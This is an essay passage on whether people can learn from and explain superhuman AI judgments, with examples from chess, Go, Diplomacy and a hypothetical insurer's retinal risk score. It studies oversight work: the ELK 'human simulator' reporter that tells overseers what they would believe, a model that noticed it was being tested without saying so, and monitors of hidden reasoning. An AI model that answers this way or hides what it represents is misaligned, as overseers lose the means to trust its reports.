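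The insurer could run Michie's test on retinal factor S. One group of doctors would study photographs marked as high or low in S, and another would study the same photographs along with the engineers' explanation of S. If the second group did no better than the first on new photographs, the explanation would have added nothing.

### New concepts or new priorities

Whether the grandmasters learned *new* concepts is a separate question, and another puzzle from the study shows why it is hard to answer. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, lets Black chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. This takes an extra move, but the pawn push weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, whereas the same sacrifice would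 lose if the pawn were not on h6.

A club player can follow that explanation. Players have long known every idea in it, including how to provoke a weakness and how to give up material for a lasting advantage. AlphaZero combined these ideas in a position where strong players wouldn't think to look for them.

Schut and colleagues largely agree. They suggest that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Their definition of "superhuman knowledge" also includes new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. Much of what they found looks like familiar concepts weighted differently.

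In another example of the same concept as the bishop puzzle, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king several moves later. Each plan makes sense when someone explains it, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less clear what the two have in common. They found statistical links between this concept and two familiar ones, gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links would hardly let anyone pick out a third example.

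The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called one of its ideas useful but "not natural". Perhaps the player had grasped something that nobody can yet put into words. Or the vector may combine several unrelated ideas, and the player learned one of them or just became more willing to consider strange moves. A sorting task would help to distinguish these possibilities, with researchers showing a player new positions from two concepts and asking which belong together. Someone who had learned the concept should be able to sort them even without a name for it.

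*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) applies a similar idea to explanations instead of players. It turns each explanation into short programs that check whether a position fits, then scores how well the explanation generalises. Its method scored 0.296, compared with 0.051 for an earlier one that picks from a list of known chess concepts. The earlier method explained a knight move in a 1980 game between Karpov and Ermenkov by pointing to a centralised knight, while the new one combined material balance, king safety and attacking pressure. These are all familiar concepts, but a combination of them can evidently explain much more than any one alone, so an explanation can be valuable even if it is only a new combination of old concepts.

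### Attempts to build on the study

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with other players. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the search for concepts exactly. The closest follow-up is probably *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), which extends the comparison of good and bad lines of play to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. It reports new strategic concepts, which is some evidence that the method works beyond AlphaZero, but finding concepts in a network is easier than teaching them to people. Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles the grandmasters received, so another team could rerun the teaching experiment with a control group.

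Lomasov and colleagues raise a different limitation, that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess positions. The network Lomasov and colleagues examined drops from grandmaster level to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Some apparent concepts in chess networks may therefore depend on familiar arrangements of pieces. Testing AlphaZero's concepts in Chess960 would show whether people or programs could reuse them outside standard chess.

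*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that few projects have tried to teach people with superhuman chess programs. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used the kind of design that the grandmaster study needed. It recommended moves to learners and gave them either no explanation, a placebo explanation or one they could act on, then tested them on further positions. But it taught forks and pins, which are standard material for beginners, and people wrote the explanations.

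In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) had a language model describe a chess program's strategy from a small tree of the program's best moves and the likely replies. They then measured how much better players did with the description. In the main experiment, the players were also language models. Descriptions based on the tree helped, though usually less than the tree itself, because they left out details. Naming the relevant concepts alone typically helped very little.

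This makes Schut and colleagues' decision to teach with moves instead of words seem sensible, at least for people who read chess moves fluently. It also suggests that even a perfect name for one of AlphaZero's concepts might not have improved anyone's play. Cui and colleagues quote the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks people can still disagree with chess programs but "have lost the ability to explain why".

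### Evidence from professional Go

The evidence from Go covers many more players but does not come from an experiment. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researcher Marc Lanctot cites a 2023 study that found human Go players had improved after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals now train with such programs and may have learned from them. But they also have stronger opponents and more games to study than earlier generations did, and there is no comparable group of professionals who trained without the programs.

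Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied how professional playing style changed between 1980 and 2026. They measured *tension*, which is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. Tension in professional games peaked in 2016–2019, after AlphaGo's victory over a top professional, and has stayed high since, close to the level in a strong program's play. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players learned to play this way from AI.

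The timing only partly supports them, because the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were improving but still far from superhuman. More tension also doesn't mean better play, since beginners' games have more of it than experts' games, and random moves produce more than professionals do. Professionals differ in keeping the whole board in play without the constant captures of beginners' games. They also make more mistakes as the number of fights grows, while the programs' error rates stay low, so they may have adopted the programs' complicated style of play faster than they gained the skill to handle it.

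## Experts who work out the reasons afterwards

Go professionals can copy a program's moves without knowing why they work, but anyone who wants to teach or defend those moves needs reasons. A *reconstruction* is a set of reasons that people work out for a machine's judgment after the machine has made it.

Suppose a navigation program directs a taxi off the motorway, and the driver tells the passenger that there must be a traffic jam ahead. If the program changed the route because of reports of a jam, the driver has correctly explained the choice. If there is a jam but the program changed the route only to avoid a toll, the driver has given a good reason for the route, but not the reason it was chosen. If the motorway is clear and the program had no reports of a jam, the driver has given a *rationalisation*, a reason that makes the choice sound sensible but neither produced it nor supports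 it.

A reconstruction can also correctly identify the basis for a model's judgment and show that it was a bad one. Researchers found, for example, that pneumonia models relied on recognising the hospital.

A doctor deciding whether to send Ana for a heart scan can act on any good reason. But Ana wants to know why she has to pay more, so she needs the actual reason for her score.

### Perfect moves with no ideas behind them

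Chess players have been working out the reasons for machine judgments since the 1970s, when Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories began compiling endgame tables. Each table gives the best move in every position with a particular small set of pieces. According to *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010), Thompson compared facing one to "playing chess against God".

The computer builds a table backwards, first marking every position in which the stronger side has already won. Next it marks the positions from which the stronger side can move to a marked position, and those in which every move by the weaker side leads to a marked position. It repeats this until it finds no more positions to mark. The round in which it marks a position shows how far away the win is.

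Michie and Johnston (1984) report in *The Creative Computer* that Thompson brought a table for the chess ending of queen against rook to a conference in Toronto in 1977. Masters could normally win this ending with the queen against any human opponent. Two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to beat the table's defence, although every position they faced was winning. The defence often separated the king and rook, which chess players learn never to do in this ending because the rook needs the king's protection.

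Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind the defence. Thompson could only tell them that each move was in the table, which held about four million positions but no goals or plans.

Each move in the table has a reason, in a sense, because every other move loses at least as quickly. But that reason is the same for all four million positions and would not help Berliner choose a move. Any more useful reason, such as "separate the rook when the queen can't attack both pieces at once", can be a good one, but it is a person's reason and not the machine's, because the calculation used nothing like it.

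But people can test such a reason unusually well, by running a proposed rule on every position in the table and counting how often it picks a best move.

### Two bishops against a knight

Endgame books used to treat two bishops against a knight as usually drawn, because of a defensive set-up that the analysts Kling and Horwitz had published in 1851. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the bishops win even against that set-up, though it can take 66 moves.

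John Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar who edited the magazine *EG*, set out to learn how. He studied the table's results for a long time, divided one of its longest wins into five phases, and published descriptions of how to win. He described the attempt in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that when researchers tested him, he had mastered only part of the ending.

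Roycroft's phases suggest why. They help a reader follow a win, but a player with the bishops also has to know which moves lead from one phase to the next, even if the defender departs from the published example.

The next ending, queen against two bishops, went worse. The researchers sent 13 grandmasters a perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to use their comments publicly. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the grandmasters. That may be right, but the other ten may have just been busy, so their silence is weak evidence that the ending can't be explained. The grandmasters also had only one line of play to work from, so they couldn't check whether their descriptions applied to any other position.

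The same project tried to have a computer find the concepts. A program called CIGOL tried to learn which positions with a king and rook against a king were illegal in chess. In one session, a user gave it two illegal positions. In the first, the kings stood on the fourth and fifth rows, and in the second on the fifth and sixth. CIGOL invented a relation, labelled it "p39", and prompted the user for a name, and the user typed "adjacent".

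The name contains more than the machine had found, although this seems like an ideal conversation between a machine and a person. At that point p39 covered just two pairs of numbers, 4 with 5 and 5 with 6. The user guessed "adjacent", and was right, because they already knew that kings may not stand next to each other anywhere on the board. When an expert names a feature that nobody understands, the name can add just as much, and people may not notice if the addition is wrong.

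### Michie's human window

Michie thought programs should work in a way people could follow from the start, so that nobody would need to reconstruct their reasons. He called the range of designs that allow this the *human window*. Van Emden and Vellino explain it in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* with two ways of playing an endgame perfectly.

One extreme is a table of moves. Anyone could look up a move in it, but they would not learn what the move was for. The other extreme is a tiny program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line of play to its end. A person can read this program and see that it is correct, but nobody could carry out the search in their head. The human window contains the designs between these extremes that people can both understand and carry out. For example, a program could divide the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the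 enemy king to the edge, and search only a few moves ahead within each stage.

Michie and Johnston accepted that such designs might perform worse, but thought the loss worthwhile because computers, unlike people, were getting cheaper. Van Emden and Vellino are more optimistic, arguing that a design with stages and goals needs far less memory than a table and far less computation than a full search, so it can also be the economical choice.

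People may not be able to understand a design even if it falls between a full lookup table and an exhaustive search. A neural network like AlphaZero's takes up much less space than a table of all chess positions would, and its search examines a tiny fraction of the possible lines. But it computes with 16,384 numbers per layer instead of with stages and goals.

Van Emden and Vellino also describe a steel mill in the 1970s where the Dutch company Hoogovens had automated a line that rolls hot slabs of steel into sheets. The operators stayed on as supervisors who could override the system. They could not follow what the computer was doing, so they had to guess whether its odd behaviour had a good reason. At first, they were tempted to step in when the computer was running the line more accurately than they could. After they learned to hold back, they failed to step in when something was wrong.

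### How Nunn turned tables into advice

The English grandmaster John Nunn had more success than Roycroft's correspondents. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books based on Thompson's tables. The books covered more than twenty endings, according to Haworth and Velliste's *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks* (1998). ChessBase's *Nunn on Understanding Chess Endgames* credits them with explaining many mysteries "in terms which human beings could understand", although their reception was mixed.

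Nunn could query the tables. Nunn (1993) says people can use them to check published theory, analyse endings from real games, and explore an ending interactively. In connection with exploration, the paper mentions *mutual zugzwangs*, positions in which neither player wants to be the one to move. A player who knows a handful of them can often see why one move works and a nearly identical one fails. If Nunn suspected that a rule held, he could look for a position that broke it and revise the rule, an opportunity the 13 grandmasters did not have.

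Even so, advice usually fails to cover every case. King and pawn against king is about the simplest ending worth studying. Haworth and Velliste count 81,650 legal positions with White to move, of which White can win 62,471. They report that people who tried to write complete rules for the ending kept finding positions the rules didn't cover, however many they added. A strong player doesn't need complete rules, since a few principles and some calculation will win most games. But those principles are only a partial reconstruction, and writers of chess books should say where they stop working.

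When larger tables covering seven-piece endings became available, Nunn (2013) re-examined a classic book's analysis of rook and two pawns against rook and one. He found that counter-intuitive ideas were relatively common and that expert players had overlooked some of them. Nunn's earlier success therefore doesn't mean that chess players now fully understand the endgame.

### Move 37

Nobody has a table of correct moves for Go, so people who explain a Go program's move have much less to check their reasons against. The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016.

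The move was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls that players learn to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo did it on the fifth. A shoulder hit there lets the opponent take secure territory along the side, and players had thought this gave away too much.

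One of AlphaGo's networks had learned to predict human moves, and it estimated the chance that a person would play this one at about one in 10,000. The figure shows that AlphaGo's other parts, which looked ahead and estimated who would win, outweighed this prediction, but it doesn't give a reason for the move.

The first reactions were mostly disbelief. Silver says that some players thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had misplaced one. On the English broadcast, one commentator called the move very strange and the other took it for a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching with colleagues at DeepMind's London office while Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology, explained the moves. Baker was taken aback and paused. Lanctot remembers the group spending the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing what AlphaGo's plan was or could be".

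People later explained the move by its effect on the centre of the board. AlphaGo gave up territory at the side in exchange for influence in the middle, where its stones later worked together. Silver describes a beautiful pattern there that ended up winning the game, and says players now regard such a move as reasonable.

That is a sensible account of why the move was good, but it may not have been AlphaGo's reason. AlphaGo calculated probabilities of winning and lines of play, and those calculations may or may not have included anything like "influence in the centre". To find out, researchers would need to probe the network for such a concept and then alter that concept to see whether AlphaGo still chose the move, as others did with the Othello network. Outsiders can't do this because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. They can analyse the position with a newer program, but they would learn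 only about that program.

The people who gave these reasons also knew that AlphaGo had won. Two games later, it answered a surprising move by Lee badly, played several more odd moves that were just bad, and lost. A strange move by a very strong program can be a discovery or a blunder, and someone who already knows the result can easily explain either one.

### Explaining a style instead of a move

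A reason that fits one move could fit by coincidence, so it helps to study many games. For their book *Game Changer* (2019), the chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan examined a large collection of AlphaZero's games. They identified recurring habits, such as pushing a pawn up the edge of the board to restrict the enemy king, or giving up material to make the remaining pieces more active.

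Other people can check whether a habit is real by counting how often it appears in games that Sadler and Regan never saw, and in games by other strong programs. That is a big improvement on a story about a single move. But a count would only confirm that AlphaZero pushes the pawn unusually often. Sadler and Regan's claim that it does so to restrict the king would still be an interpretation.

Experts can also try out a machine's habits. *AI Finds A Way* includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances between European powers. Meta's program Diplodocus played Germany, traditionally a land power, with mostly ships. This left its border with France weak, but most people playing France didn't attack. Zijlstra thinks they saw no threat in a German navy. Someone could check that reason by asking them. Zijlstra also noticed that Diplodocus would abandon its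 home territory for regions that were easier to defend. A milder version of this helped Zijlstra keep pace with the program for much of one tournament. That success suggests the idea is good, but reveals little about how Diplodocus arrived at it.

Cicero, another of Meta's Diplomacy programs, often stopped writing to players it was about to betray. An opponent might have guessed, correctly, that the silence was tactical. Cicero drafted messages that matched its real plans, and a filter then rejected any that would be a strategic mistake to send. People could confirm this reason because they had built the filter. When a habit emerges from training instead, there may be no separate component that explains it.

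The broadest evidence on whether people benefit from superhuman play is a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, which covers more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a strong program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. A smaller difference meant a better decision. Human decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

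So the programs may have encouraged players to drop old habits and experiment, as Shin and colleagues suggest. The study doesn't show that anyone's explanations were correct, because a player can improve by memorising the moves a program often plays. Silver describes a similar case with *joseki*, the standard corner sequences. During training, the later program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the sequences that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some with its own. Professionals now study the new sequences and play them in top competitions, which they can do without agreeing on why they are better.

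### Proofs that people can simplify

In mathematics, it matters much less whether people recover the machine's own reasons. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was about 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition mentions at most three true-or-false variables. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the hypothesis was that, for some fixed number δ above zero, every method would need at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case.

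On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of this, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), based on an algorithm that one of its internal models had found. The title means that for any positive δ, however small, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(δn) steps once n is large enough. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in the proof-checking language Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

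A simpler proof may have little in common with the route the AI took, but this doesn't make it a rationalisation. Any valid proof fully supports the theorem, so a different one is as good as the original, and often better because people can learn from it. The first proof had already settled that the result was true, and the simpler ones helped people see why. Neither kind of proof would explain what led the AI to the idea, but the theorem doesn't depend on that.

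Ana's score is different, because she could accept every fact about her retina and still reasonably deny that her score should be 74. The number depends on which customers the insurer trained its model on and how. Two insurers might score the same photograph differently without either miscalculating. If a doctor found a convincing sign of heart disease in the photograph, that would support charging Ana more, but it wouldn't show that the model had used the sign. The Court of Justice requires the insurer to explain the procedure it "actually applied", so giving a different good reason isn't enough.

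### Testing a doctor's explanation of Ana's score

An eye doctor looked at Ana's photograph and found nothing unusual. Now the insurer tells the doctor that the photograph scored 74, well above the cutoff of 60, and asks for another look. This time the doctor notices that several small vessels branch at sharp angles, and suggests that this explains the score.

The doctor may have spotted part of retinal factor S. But a person who has been told there is a problem will look until they find something odd, and most photographs contain something slightly odd. The insurer has a few ways to find out which has happened.

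It can start by asking the doctor to predict scores the model has yet to give. The doctor writes the reason down as a rule, "more sharp branching means a higher score", and someone else uses it on 200 new pairs of photographs to choose which one in each pair should score higher. Someone guessing would get about 100 pairs right, and would get between 86 and 114 right about 95 percent of the time. If the rule gets 130 right, it reflects something about how the model scores. But if it gets only 104 right when the two people in each pair are the same age, the rule was mostly picking out older customers, and it doesn't explain why Ana scored higher than other people her age.

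Writing the rule down is important because experts often leave things out when they explain themselves. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes an experiment on diagnosing 19 soybean diseases. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, helped turn his expertise into rules, which correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 376 new cases. A program that learned its rules from 307 diagnosed examples got more than 99 percent right. Jacobsen revised his rules until they reached 93 percent, then gave up and adopted the program's. The eye doctor could recognise S fairly well but describe it badly, which is the opposite problem to a rationalisation. To check for this, the insurer should also have the doctor judge the pairs directly, without the rule.

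A good explanation should also fail when the score is false. The insurer could give the doctor 40 photographs and say that all of them scored high, although 20 scored low. If the doctor finds sharp branching in 16 of the real high scorers and only 4 of the low scorers, the explanation distinguishes the two groups. If the counts are 16 and 15, the doctor can explain a high score whether or not it is real, and the explanation Ana received is worthless. Go commentators could take a similar test with moves that a program had considered and rejected. Anyone who explained those as fluently as the program's actual choices would be relying on its reputation.

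Finally, several experts can work separately and compare their reasons, as the volunteers who named features in mugshots did. Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they might have learned the same things. Michie and Hayes-Michie knew of no way to check one of Thompson's tables except to compare it with another that somebody had built from scratch, since a copy would repeat any errors. Five eye doctors who trained from the same textbooks are less independent than two tables built separately. They might all blame sharp branching because the textbooks link it to heart disease. Some of the five should therefore get the false scores, to show whether they also agree about photographs that the model rated as low-risk.

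Even a reason that passes could explain only a small part of a score. The model added 30 points to Ana's score because of S, and sharp branching might account for 5 of them. The insurer would have to say that this reason is only partial, as Ben's bank should have said about his four worst features.

If the reason fails, the doctor's observation could still be useful to Ana, provided nobody presents it as the reason for her premium:

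> I noticed some sharp branching in the small vessels of your eye, which may be worth mentioning to your own doctor. I noticed it only after I heard your score, and our tests found no sign that it affects the score.

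## Explanations written by the model itself

An eye doctor can only guess at what raised Ana's score, but a model that writes prose might be able to report it. Although the insurer's network outputs only a number, engineers could attach a language model to it and train that model to describe what the network represents.

Such a description could be *fluent*, meaning that it reads well, without being faithful. It could also be fluent and faithful but have no *teaching value*, if people learn no more with it than from examples alone (Michie's test). A reader can judge fluency from the text, but testing faithfulness takes experiments on the model, and testing teaching value takes experiments on people.

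### Two reporters with the same training error

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary automated vault that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor uses a camera's picture and a possible sequence of actions by the vault's machinery to predict what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people like. But some sequences might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows one. To predict that video correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow, although people watching would see nothing wrong.

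Engineers could try to extract this information by adding a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's latent representation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on easy cases, where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the easy cases. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* outputs what a person would conclude from the video. The two give different answers only when the video would fool people.

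Both reporters have the same training error, so it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Mistakes in the training answers would favour the simulator. If people got 20 of 1,000 answers wrong, a perfect simulator would match all 1,000 and a perfect translator only 980. Christiano and colleagues argue that training could produce a simulator, but they don't claim to have observed this.

The insurer would face the same problem if it trained a reporter on photographs for which eye doctors had confidently explained the score. The table gives invented examples.

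| Photograph | What raised the score | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Wide vessels | "Wide vessels" | "Wide vessels" |
| Used in training | Bleeding | "Bleeding" | "Bleeding" |
| Ana's | Mostly retinal factor S | Some description of S | "Vessels that have aged early" |

The vault is the easier case, because everyone understands what a stolen diamond is, and somebody could open the vault and look. Nobody can check a description of S this way, because nobody knows what a correct one would look like. A doctor asked to choose the better explanation might well prefer a false one, such as "vessels that have aged early", to a true one that sounds vaguer, such as "a faint unevenness across the upper retina". Training on doctors' approval would then reward the human simulator.

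*ARC's first technical report*, the organisation's announcement, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Even an honest translator would have trouble with S, because the human model has nothing that corresponds to it.

One proposed fix is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes, since a simple human simulator would use only the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a doctor would find aged vessels and sharp branching equally plausible as reasons for Ana's score. The reporter could use the network's numbers to pick one at random. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without describing it.

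Altering the vessels in the photograph could still show that the explanation "vessels that have aged early" is false, but the insurer would then need a correct one.

### Good moves with bad commentary

Some game-playing models already write explanations. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, trained a language model called LoGos to analyse a Go position in words and then choose a move. They first trained it on 10 million positions annotated by the Go program KataGo, about 100,000 pieces of Go commentary, and examples of step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and programming. They then improved it by trial and error, rewarding it for choosing moves that KataGo ranked highly and for accurately estimating the chance of winning, regardless of whether its analysis was true.

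Strong amateur players then judged a sample of its responses.

| Explanation | Good move | Bad move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 121 | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 60 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 37 | 3 |

LoGos chose a good Go move in 96.5 percent of cases, but only about 55 percent of its explanations were correct, so readers can't rely on an explanation even when they know the move is good. Go has more than 600 technical terms, and LoGos sometimes misused them. It also used phrases, such as "establishing strong positional influence", that fit too many opening moves to explain much about any one of them.

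*AI Finds A Way* cites this work as a sign that superhuman models can now justify their actions in English, and suggests that this may help people learn faster. LoGos is weak evidence for this. It scored 88.6 percent on a test of choosing moves, about the same as a program that imitates top amateurs and professionals (87.8 percent), so its moves may involve few concepts that Go players lack. The amateurs who judged the explanations assessed whether each one suited the position, so an explanation they marked as correct is a good reason for the move but may not be why LoGos chose it.

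In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected Leela, a chess network that plays at a near-superhuman level but produces no words, to a small language model. They trained the connection on questions that a computer could check, such as which pieces would attack a square after several moves. A larger language model supplied the first examples of full explanations. In each of seven further rounds, the new system, QUEEN, wrote explanations of the positions that three promising moves would lead to. Another language model combined these into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. A filter removed explanations that recommended illegal or inferior moves but did not check the prose.

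QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, just below the median grandmaster's 2730 on the chess site Lichess. GPT-5.6-Sol, a language model acting as judge, gave QUEEN's explanations 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but only 2.76 for conceptual coherence, which includes using ideas such as forks and pins correctly. The judge gave its own explanations 3.61 for conceptual coherence, although it plays more than 600 points worse than QUEEN. It may have favoured its own writing, but two other general-purpose models that play worse than QUEEN also scored higher than QUEEN for coherence.

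Bhaskar and colleagues think their method can't teach QUEEN to describe patterns it has never seen described in words, and that false descriptions can carry over from one round to the next. If they are right, QUEEN would be least reliable when explaining ideas nobody has written about, which are the ones people most want explained.

The researchers also checked whether QUEEN was copying Leela's preferred move and making up an explanation for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five reasonable moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 538 times. This makes copying unlikely, but QUEEN's explanations could still be wrong about why it chose its moves. Because QUEEN writes the explanation before its final recommendation, researchers could test this by removing a threat from the text and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

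### Asking a model to define a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, who had argued that people need new words for machine concepts, tested the idea on Gemma, a small language model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added one new word and kept all of Gemma's existing weights fixed. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training adjusted only the new word's list.

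To teach Gemma a word for single-sentence answers, for example, they took 700 questions, added a request for an answer of the new kind, and paired each question with one-sentence answers. Training changed the word's numbers until Gemma tended to produce such answers. They then measured the word's effect on new questions:

effect = (result with the word − ordinary result) / (result in the training examples − ordinary result)

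Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. An effect of 98 percent therefore means that the new word cut the average answer to about two sentences.

Because the rest of the model had not changed, the researchers could ask it in plain English what the word meant. They either asked for synonyms or used a 12-item questionnaire, and a larger model summarised the answers as a definition. The researchers had trained one new word to produce incorrect answers, without ever giving Gemma a description of it, and Gemma described those answers as "like a digital shrug".

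A model can also make up a definition, so they tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the word, a method they call *plug-in evaluation*.

| What the word stood for | Effect of the word | Effect of the definition | Effect of the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Incorrect answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
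| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definitions often worked nearly as well as the words, but a high score doesn't show that a definition is right. The definition for incorrect answers included replying with random words or strings of characters. That produces very bad answers, but gibberish is a different concept from incorrectness.

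Hewitt and colleagues use the term *machine-only synonyms* for words that work as synonyms on a model although people would see little connection between them. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its word for single-sentence answers, one of them was "lack". Asking Gemma for "lack" answers reduced their average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than a list of three ingredients. The word also shortened answers from Gemini, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

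Other synonyms may be left over from the start of training, when the researchers gave each new word the numbers of an existing one. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". Plug-in evaluation showed that "solitary" was a bad explanation, since it had an effect of only 2 percent. It could not show that "lack" was a bad explanation, because it tests how a definition affects a model, not how a person would understand it. In a similar test for people, a person could read the definition and then sort new answers by whether they fit it.

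These were also concepts that people already had, so the researchers could recognise a poor definition. But a word can change a model's answers even if nobody can say what the word means. The researchers came closer to an unfamiliar concept with a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would be more likely to write than a reference answer. A person would struggle to pick these out, but Gemma produced them 67 percent of the time when given the new word, compared with 28 percent when given five examples instead.

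Ana's insurer could use a word for S in the same way, to find or generate photographs with a lot of S. But if the model defined S as "unrivalled", the definition wouldn't help Ana understand why she has to pay more, even if it passed plug-in evaluation.

### Turning internal activity into text

Other tools translate a model's latent representations into text without prompting the model to explain them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the language model being studied. One learns to turn a latent representation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the representation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original.

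This reward doesn't depend on people's approval, so training doesn't directly favour a human simulator. But training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or understandable text either. The two copies could come to use the word "lack" to mean brevity, which would mislead a human reader without making the reconstruction any worse.

The descriptions seem informative so far. In tests on three Claude models, they became more informative as training went on, and they revealed details the model could infer from context, such as a user's occupation. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they pointed to cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up these findings with independent methods, which was possible because "being tested" is a familiar concept that investigators know how to look for. If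 a description left out something like S, investigators might be able to tell from a poor reconstruction that something was missing, but not what it was.

A simpler kind of tool lists words associated with a representation. In preliminary results published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that one such tool, the J++ lens, revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Because it outputs existing words, it can only approximate a concept that has no word. It also filters out words that seem spurious, which makes the output cleaner but could remove important words that only the model treats as synonyms.

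Demand for these tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He says that turning internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor also doesn't need to be as reliable as a letter to Ana, because a person can investigate its false alarms, whereas Ana would have to rely on the letter.

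### Highly rated explanations that did not teach

Even a correct explanation of a simple idea may not help people. In the trial by Ai and colleagues, machine-written explanations made no significant difference, although people only had to learn to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from the other four gives one bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits. This idea is easy to understand, so the lack of a concept doesn't explain why the explanations failed to help.

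The language models were not explaining their own judgments either, but rules that a separate program had learned from example circuits. Some models translated the rules into English, others combined the translations, and three scored the results on qualities such as accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The researchers then checked the top quarter by hand. For one task, they found that other high-scoring explanations made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure, so high scores did not even guarantee accuracy.

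The differences between the groups could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41 for the three tasks), though a trial of this size could also have missed a modest benefit. The short expert explanations seemed to help people who had started well, raising their circuit scores by about one standard deviation compared with practice alone.

Ai and colleagues suspect that length was the problem. The experts stated the core rule briefly, whereas the machine-written explanations were well structured but wordy, and the judges did not penalise the wordiness. If the insurer let a language model choose between two letters to Ana, the model might pick the longer one even if the shorter one would help her more. It would be better to have a few customers use each letter to compare new photographs.

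## Counterfactual explanations when nothing visible or changeable decides

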